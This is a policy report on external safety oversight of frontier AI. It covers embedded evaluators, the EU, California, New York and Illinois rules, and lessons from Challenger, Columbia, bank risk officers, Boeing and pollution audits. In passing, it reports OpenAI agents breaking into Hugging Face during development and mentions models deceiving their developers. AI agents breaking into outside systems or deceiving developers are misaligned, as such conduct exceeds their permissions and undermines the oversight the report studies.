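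None of these cases shows a developer postponing, restricting or cancelling a launch at a real cost because of an outside finding. A company might have done so quietly, since it has little reason to announce that an assessor found its model unsafe. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR published its November work, but this doesn't show Anthropic ignoring a warning, because METR had judged the risk from the July models to be low and hadn't objected to the new model.

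Timing also limits the assessors' influence. METR's review of the August risk report came out 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed, which is about the typical gap between major releases. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only the finished model would not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors who can observe a model during training have a better chance of warning of problems before the company has promised customers a launch date.

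Assessors also need someone to act on their warnings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. A company could give the findings more weight without letting an assessor block a model indefinitely. For instance, it could promise to delay a release for up to two weeks after an assessor reports a serious unresolved danger. During that time, the SSC or Anthropic's trust would decide whether to allow the release and give its reasons in writing.

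## What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI in the EU or the United States gives a developer's safety officer the power to block a release. The EU's code of practice describes an executive much like a safety officer, but signing it is voluntary. California and New York mainly require disclosure, while Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The law is stricter for some AI products, such as medical devices, which an outside body can keep off the market by refusing a certificate.

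### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act lets each company decide how to organise this work internally. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

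The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, require a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law therefore provides a power to stop a frontier model, but gives it to a regulator.

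Signatories to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria, and the chapter doesn't name anyone who can refuse to proceed on the company's behalf.

Under the chapter, a company is presumed to have divided responsibility for risks properly if a board committee or an independent body oversees them and the executives who run research or products manage them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor those managers without running research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit then checks whether the arrangement works. An Anthropic executive who led research while serving as Responsible Scaling Officer would not fit the monitoring role, although the company could give that role to someone else or defend a different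 arrangement.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, but the chapter sets no minimum. It lists protection from retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture. It doesn't give the monitoring executive a fixed term or require the board to approve their dismissal.

Qualified outsiders, as well as the company's own staff, must evaluate a model. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the code's process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

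The first exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. A company could therefore use it for a smaller version of an existing model, but probably not for its most powerful model yet. The second exception is easier to abuse, because a company might offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept. As a safeguard, the chapter says companies should search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A company that still finds no evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

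The company must include any available reports from outside evaluators in the file it sends to the Commission's AI Office. The evaluators can't block the release, but the AI Office can use their reports as evidence when deciding whether to exercise its own powers.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. When it releases a model, the company must also disclose how far outsiders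 took part in the assessment. The law sets no minimum for outside involvement, so a company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that outsiders did very little testing.

SB 53 doesn't require a safety officer or veto power, but it can make a company's promise of either one legally binding. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework said that no model could be released without the safety officer's signature, a chief executive who released one anyway would be breaking the law. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company can change an inconvenient rule, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

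Whistleblower protection may help a safety officer more. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is her job. The company may not retaliate against her for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over her about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If she sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

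The law protects disclosure, however, and a refusal to sign may not count as one. An officer who only withheld her signature might have a weaker claim than one who also sent the chief executive a memo explaining the danger. An embedded assessor has less protection, because legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions late in the process, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the amendments. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

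SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the incident meets another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the company arguably had no duty to report the break-in under this law.

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on other grounds. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged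 violations, and court orders to end the practices. A court order could restrict OpenAI's testing, which an SB 53 fine could not do. California's separate agreement with OpenAI on the powers of the company's board committee binds only OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act closely follows SB 53. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires developers to publish a similar framework, but it gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. It has no whistleblower section.

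The version that legislators passed in 2025 was much stronger. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version and contains neither rule. It instead requires developers to describe their "internal governance practices". The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

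New York's bill originally required an outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement in an amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Some journalists still report that the state requires one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication rules, so the state may later ask for more detail about outside assessments.

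Fines of this size are small compared with the cost of a delayed launch. If a three-week delay would cost a company $50 million, it would be $49 million better off ignoring its own framework, even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. Under the EU's ceiling, a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, so with a one-in-twelve chance of the maximum, the expected fine would equal the cost of the delay. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the cost of a breach in either place.

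### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audit

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. According to Legal Dive, developers would also have needed the ability to shut a model down quickly, and could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat violation.

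A draft of SB 53 restored the audit but set its start date at 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that draft. The final law does not include the audit.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's main requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted, but may require auditors to read it on the premises or forbid them to take notes.

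The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm paid to install a developer's models could audit that developer. It also has no rule on changing auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, bars an auditor after ten consecutive years and restricts the other services it may sell to the platform.

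The Illinois audit bears directly on safety officers because the auditor must assess in detail the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. A thorough auditor could therefore ask who can dismiss the safety officer, whether her budget was cut and how often executives overrode her. Within 30 days the company must publish the report and a summary, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets, security or legal compliance. A company would struggle to claim trade secrecy for a finding that its safety officer has no veto.

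But the Act doesn't require the company to give her a veto or to fix what the auditor finds. A release doesn't have to wait for the audit either. A company that releases a major model about every 110 days could launch three between yearly audits. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for a missing audit or a breach of the company's framework. But the Act appears to entitle the attorney general only to a redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have provided the full text on request, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

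The Illinois Act is the only US law that requires third-party audits of frontier AI, but New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Act more broadly, as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

Other legislators are moving towards licensed auditors. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations from 1 January, according to the California State Senate. A second California law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license verification organisations and require audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation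 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The same draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, so it could replace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that the argument over federal override was still going on in early December.

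### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that disclosure laws leave companies to describe their own behaviour. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois Act as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the August risk report shows why outside scrutiny can matter when a company's statement is accurate but vague.

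A legal duty to commission audits also prevents a company from cancelling or narrowing an audit when the results look awkward. If every large developer has to pay for one, a careful company doesn't fall behind its rivals by paying for its own.

Cost is the weakest objection, at least for the developers the Illinois Act covers. Brundage and colleagues estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for the most limited kind of frontier audit, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Engineers' time would add to this, and so would any duplication if several states passed different rules. The Illinois Act allows a developer to comply through a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent audits.

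The shortage of assessors is a better objection. California's legislators thought the industry might need until 2030 to be ready, and the EU's code has an exception for companies that can't find an assessor. The few existing specialists would also have to stop advising the companies they audit, which would make the shortage worse. If a law creates demand faster than people can learn the work, general accounting firms may fill the gap with staff who can check signatures but can't evaluate a biology test. Announcing the start date well in advance gives firms a reason to train people, and the Illinois Act allows about 18 months.

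TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, warned that Illinois was asking private firms to make highly subjective safety judgements without national standards to guide them, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. The Act mostly avoids this problem because auditors check whether the company followed the rules, not whether its models are safe. But this leaves the audit open to the criticism that it will be a box-ticking exercise, since a developer with a weak framework could pass every year and advertise the result. An audit of safety itself would be more useful but would require the auditor to make many more disputable judgements.

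New York City's law on hiring software suggests that a narrow duty can achieve little. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published bias audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its software, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is right. Frontier developers would find it harder to claim that they aren't covered, since there are only a handful of them and the Illinois Act defines them by computing power and revenue.

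OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. They may have wanted their rivals bound by the same rule, or expected the audit to cost them little. A compliance audit seems worth requiring, mainly because it would reveal whether the safety officer has the powers the company claims, but it would be a poor substitute for testing the models.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems focus on how people will use the AI. They cover AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and border control.

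Most providers of systems on the list can assess their own compliance. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or deciding who receives a benefit checks its own documents and quality controls, then declares that it complies. The exception is biometrics, such as systems that identify people by their faces. The provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise a *notified body*, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the system. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

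AI in a regulated product follows that product's existing assessment procedure. If medical device law already requires a notified body to assess a program that reads X-rays, the same assessment covers the AI Act's requirements.

A notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may have taken part in designing or marketing the system, and they may not sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The provider still chooses the body and pays its fees. When a notified body examines a biometric system, it can ask for more evidence, run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate, and get access to the training data where necessary. If the body refuses a certificate, the provider can't legally sell the system in the EU. The body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate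 it has granted. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI lack this kind of power.

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person overseeing them can interrupt them safely, with a stop button or something similar. An organisation that uses such a system must give the overseer the training and authority she needs, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseer in a benefits office could therefore switch off a program that was wrongly rejecting claims, although the Act's rules on oversight don't protect her from a manager who wanted it left on.

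None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, and a biometrics company needs them to assess itself. Once the duties apply, most breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

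### Clinical safety officers in England

England already requires a named safety officer for health software, including software that uses AI. The requirement comes from two standards issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other health organisation that puts the software into use. The manufacturer and the health organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, who has a current professional registration and knows how to manage risk.

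Suppose a company sells a program that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Its clinical safety officer leads a search for ways the program could hurt a patient, for example by placing an X-ray showing a collapsed lung at the back. The team estimates how likely and how serious each hazard is, adds controls and keeps a record called a hazard log. It then explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital's officer repeats the process for local conditions, since the hospital may have older scanners or nobody to read the rest of the queue at night.

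Two clinicians in different organisations therefore look at the same product, and the second has no stake in selling it. Each is still an employee or contractor of the organisation they check. The standards give neither an explicit veto, and senior management remains responsible for accepting the risk and going ahead. But if an officer refuses to endorse the safety case, her employer will find it very hard to show that it has met the standard.

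Her professional registration strengthens her position, because her manager knows that a doctor who signs a safety case she knows is false could lose her licence. But the standards don't protect her from dismissal in the way EU law protects a data protection officer, and they set no fines. A hospital that ignored them would be more likely to face trouble from its commissioners, or in court if a patient was harmed.

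### Chief AI officers in US agencies

US federal agencies have chief AI officers, whose powers are partly the opposite of a veto. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires each agency to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Someone in the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system must also review it, but this is an internal review rather than an independent assessment.

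An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the safeguards. But the chief AI officer can waive one or more safeguards for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. For example, if a disaster agency needed a damage-mapping program the morning after a hurricane, people might well die while it waited for a full test. The officer must track waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary.

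The officer is also supposed to promote the agency's use of AI, and so has a reason to find that a safeguard is an obstacle. No one outside the agency has to approve the waiver. A safer rule would let someone without responsibility for adoption grant waivers, or have them expire after a few weeks unless a second official renewed them. The memorandum sets no fine, so its main sanction is the order to stop using the system.

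### Duties, stop powers and penalties

The table sets out the position in December 2026, including duties that have not yet begun.

| Law or rule | Duty | Who holds it | Power to stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Divide responsibility for severe risks, provide resources, obtain outside evaluation with two exceptions | Signatory companies | No named officer has one; the Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act itself |
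| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; disclose outside assessment; protect whistleblowers | Large frontier developers; whistleblower protection applies to all frontier developers | None, unless the company's framework creates one | Up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure and framework rules |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; disclose outside assessment | Large frontier developers | None, unless the company's framework creates one | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
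| Illinois Act, audits from January 2028 | Obtain a yearly independent compliance audit | Large frontier developers | The auditor has none | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Assess the system before sale, with a notified body for some biometrics and many regulated products | Provider | A notified body can refuse a certificate; users must suspend a risky system | Usually up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
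| England's DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Appoint a clinical safety officer and produce a safety case | Software manufacturer and health organisation | No explicit veto for the officer | No fine in the standards |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI | Federal agency | The agency must stop non-compliant use, but its chief AI officer can waive safeguards | No fine |

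## Evidence from spaceflight, aviation, banking and pollution control

Even a safety officer or auditor required by law may give in when a launch is late or a customer is angry. AI companies have had such people for only a few years, so the best evidence on how they behave under pressure comes from older industries. Much of it comes from accident inquiries, which describe failures in detail but leave out the launches that somebody stopped in time. Studies of banks cover both good and bad performers, but the banks chose how much power to give their risk officers. Only a trial with pollution auditors in India randomly assigned the auditing arrangements and measured the effects.

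### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The evening before, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch, but then changed its advice.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight an unusual amount of soot had blown past the first seal. In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings below 53°F.

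George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said Thiokol's recommendation against launching appalled him. But he also said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and only had to maintain its recommendation to use it.

Instead, Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again. According to Boisjoly, the senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody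 spoke.

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund later testified that he changed his mind because that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove this. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how the O-rings behaved in the cold, but he still had no number to give when NASA asked him to quantify his concern.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, pointed out that the shuttle had already flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds. If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is:

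**(1 − p)²⁴**

If each shuttle flight independently has a probability *p* of ending in loss, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^24, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 12%. The 24 successful flights before Challenger's final launch were therefore compatible with losing a shuttle on one flight in eight or nine, on average, and none of them had launched in such cold weather.

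The officials who could have called off the launch never heard about the argument because the manager of Marshall's shuttle office decided not to report it to the level above him. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of a 53-degree limit, though hindsight may have influenced his testimony. The senior officials also did not know that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches after an O-ring failed to seal in 1985. Mulloy had imposed that constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row.

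The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". But Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated later accounts. Nobody disputes, though, that Thiokol reversed itself. NASA never overrode the contractor, so a rule against doing so would not have saved the crew.

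NASA's safety staff played no part in the decision. According to the Rogers Commission's chapter on the "silent safety program", nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

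More staff might have noticed that the danger was growing. O-ring damage or leakage in the type of joint that later failed had appeared on only one of the first nine flights, but it appeared on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Marshall's head of quality said afterwards that if anyone had put the data together properly, the pattern "just jumps off the page".

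### Columbia

The Rogers Commission wanted NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and enough staff to use it. NASA set up a headquarters office within months. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office's head never received that authority, and safety teams elsewhere still got their money from the programmes they checked. The board was investigating the loss of a second shuttle and another seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth in February 2003.

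NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". Offshore oil workers have the same kind of stop-work authority. The board found that NASA's account of its safety culture did not match reality. Safety staff sat on the teams that discussed the foam strike but were largely silent.

The way NASA paid for safety work helps explain their silence. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so its budget determined how much checking it received. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also organised the supposedly separate safety review before each launch, so he was assessing his own work. The headquarters safety office had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but it lacked the means to do its own detailed analysis and relied largely on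 the programme's evidence.

Waivers had also become routine. The shuttle had 4,222 components in the most critical categories, meaning their failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

As with Challenger, the people who were worried had to prove there was a danger. Engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which could have shown whether the damage threatened the flight. Managers refused, and the engineers then had to prove the threat without the pictures. They relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item when the managers in charge met.

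The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Programme managers would have to ask the authority for exceptions. Previously, the programme had granted its own exceptions, and it was up to safety engineers to object afterwards.

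In 2002, a task force had suggested a simpler arrangement in which NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety organisation would each hold one of "three keys" to a launch. The board thought this was imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down flight preparations.

The board had drawn on organisations that seemed to manage danger well. The US Navy's reactor programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the same reasoning as for the shuttle's 24 flights, that record would be unlikely if the yearly risk per reactor were above about 1 in 1,800. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, and its technical staff own the safety requirements. The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. The launches it verified had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared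 with 14.6% for commercial launches.

These comparisons are weak evidence at best. The board chose organisations that had done well and did not look for failed organisations with the same structure. The launch figures came from a briefing at the Aerospace Corporation's own forum. Air Force and commercial customers may also have flown different rockets or spent different amounts on testing.

### What NASA built afterwards

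NASA created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, outside the shuttle programme's management. It also founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA (2004) described as providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, the group that checked NASA's preparations for returning to flight concluded that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

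In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because more foam might break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight does not show that Griffin was right. The objections had reached the top of the agency before the launch, and it was clear who had decided to proceed.

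The more recent record is mixed. In 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule, which developed thruster problems on the way. Boeing maintained that the capsule was safe, but NASA decided to bring it back empty, despite considerable harm to its supplier and its own plans. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

An investigation published in February 2026 nevertheless found serious failures in how NASA handled the flight. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that NASA did not initially class the flight as a serious mishap, which its administrator, Jared Isaacman, attributed to internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that witnesses described yelling in meetings,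 colleagues berating safety engineers, and a climate in which people ignored dissent. Although the final decision was cautious, an independent structure evidently did not protect everyone in it from that treatment.

### Risk officers and bank losses

Banks offer a larger sample. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored the strength of risk management each year at 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether it had an independent director with financial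 experience, and whether it met more often than average.

The main measure of danger was a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across all banks and years, this averaged 4.7%. Banks with a score one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had falls about 11% smaller during 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with falls 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method. At the upper end, that would reduce an average fall of 4.7% to about 4.1%.

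Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly not associated with better returns. The result for risk officers fits the Basel Committee's advice to give them direct access to the board.

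Neither study proves that a powerful risk officer prevents losses, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint more powerful risk officers. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, half are cautious and lose 10% in a crisis, and half are aggressive and lose 30%. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones have powerful risk officers, banks with powerful officers lose 14% on average and the others lose 26%, even though the officers have no effect on losses.

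Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture, and found that a higher score still went with lower risk the following year. But a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To account for this, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis. The results were similar.

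That method works only if the changes at similar-sized banks affected a bank's later losses through its risk management alone. Banks of the same size may have had other things in common, such as a move into new businesses after Congress loosened banking law in 1999. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledged that cause was very difficult to establish. They also found that banks that did badly in 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which supports the cultural explanation.

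The evidence for the risk officer is weaker than the evidence for the overall score. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the components, smaller falls in share price and a lower proportion of bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee. The officer's relative pay was linked mainly to higher profits. The score doesn't measure whether the officer could block a trade. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, including those that lost heavily, so merely having one offered little protection.

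### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of an aircraft manufacturer check and approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most government inspectors could, and commercial flying became very safe while the FAA relied on such delegation. But the manufacturer's managers still control their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 survey that Boeing conducted of its certifying employees while they were working on the MAX. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

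The survey measured whether employees felt pressure, which doesn't show that they approved anything unsafe. The committee also found cases in which certifying employees had important information that the FAA did not receive. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

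In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who would act for it in certification, and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. But in August 2021 the FAA told Boeing that about a third of a small sample of these employees had reported pressure or other obstacles. The sample was too small to show whether conditions had improved since 2016, but the reports suggest that a legal role in certification does not by itself make employees feel free to object.

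### The Nimrod adviser

Assessors from outside the company that did the work can also fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had hired another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review, published by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in October 2009, examined what had gone wrong.

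The safety case should have exposed the fire hazard. Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved instead assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems presented its work as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry accepted them.

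QinetiQ worked for the ministry, so it had no obvious reason to protect BAE. But the ministry's project team wanted the safety case finished, so QinetiQ would have disappointed its customer by raising problems. Nobody seems to have checked whether QinetiQ had done the work behind its approval. After the review, the government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military aircraft.

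### The Gujarat audit trial

Large polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator's help.

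The trial covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers from local technical colleges then went back and repeated a random 20% of the pollutant readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

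The repeat measurements showed that 59% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but auditors in the old system reported only 7%. Their readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them had invented or adjusted the numbers. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly about factories in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

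Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This makes sense because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as temporary closure, for extreme violations, and honest audits made those violations much harder to hide.

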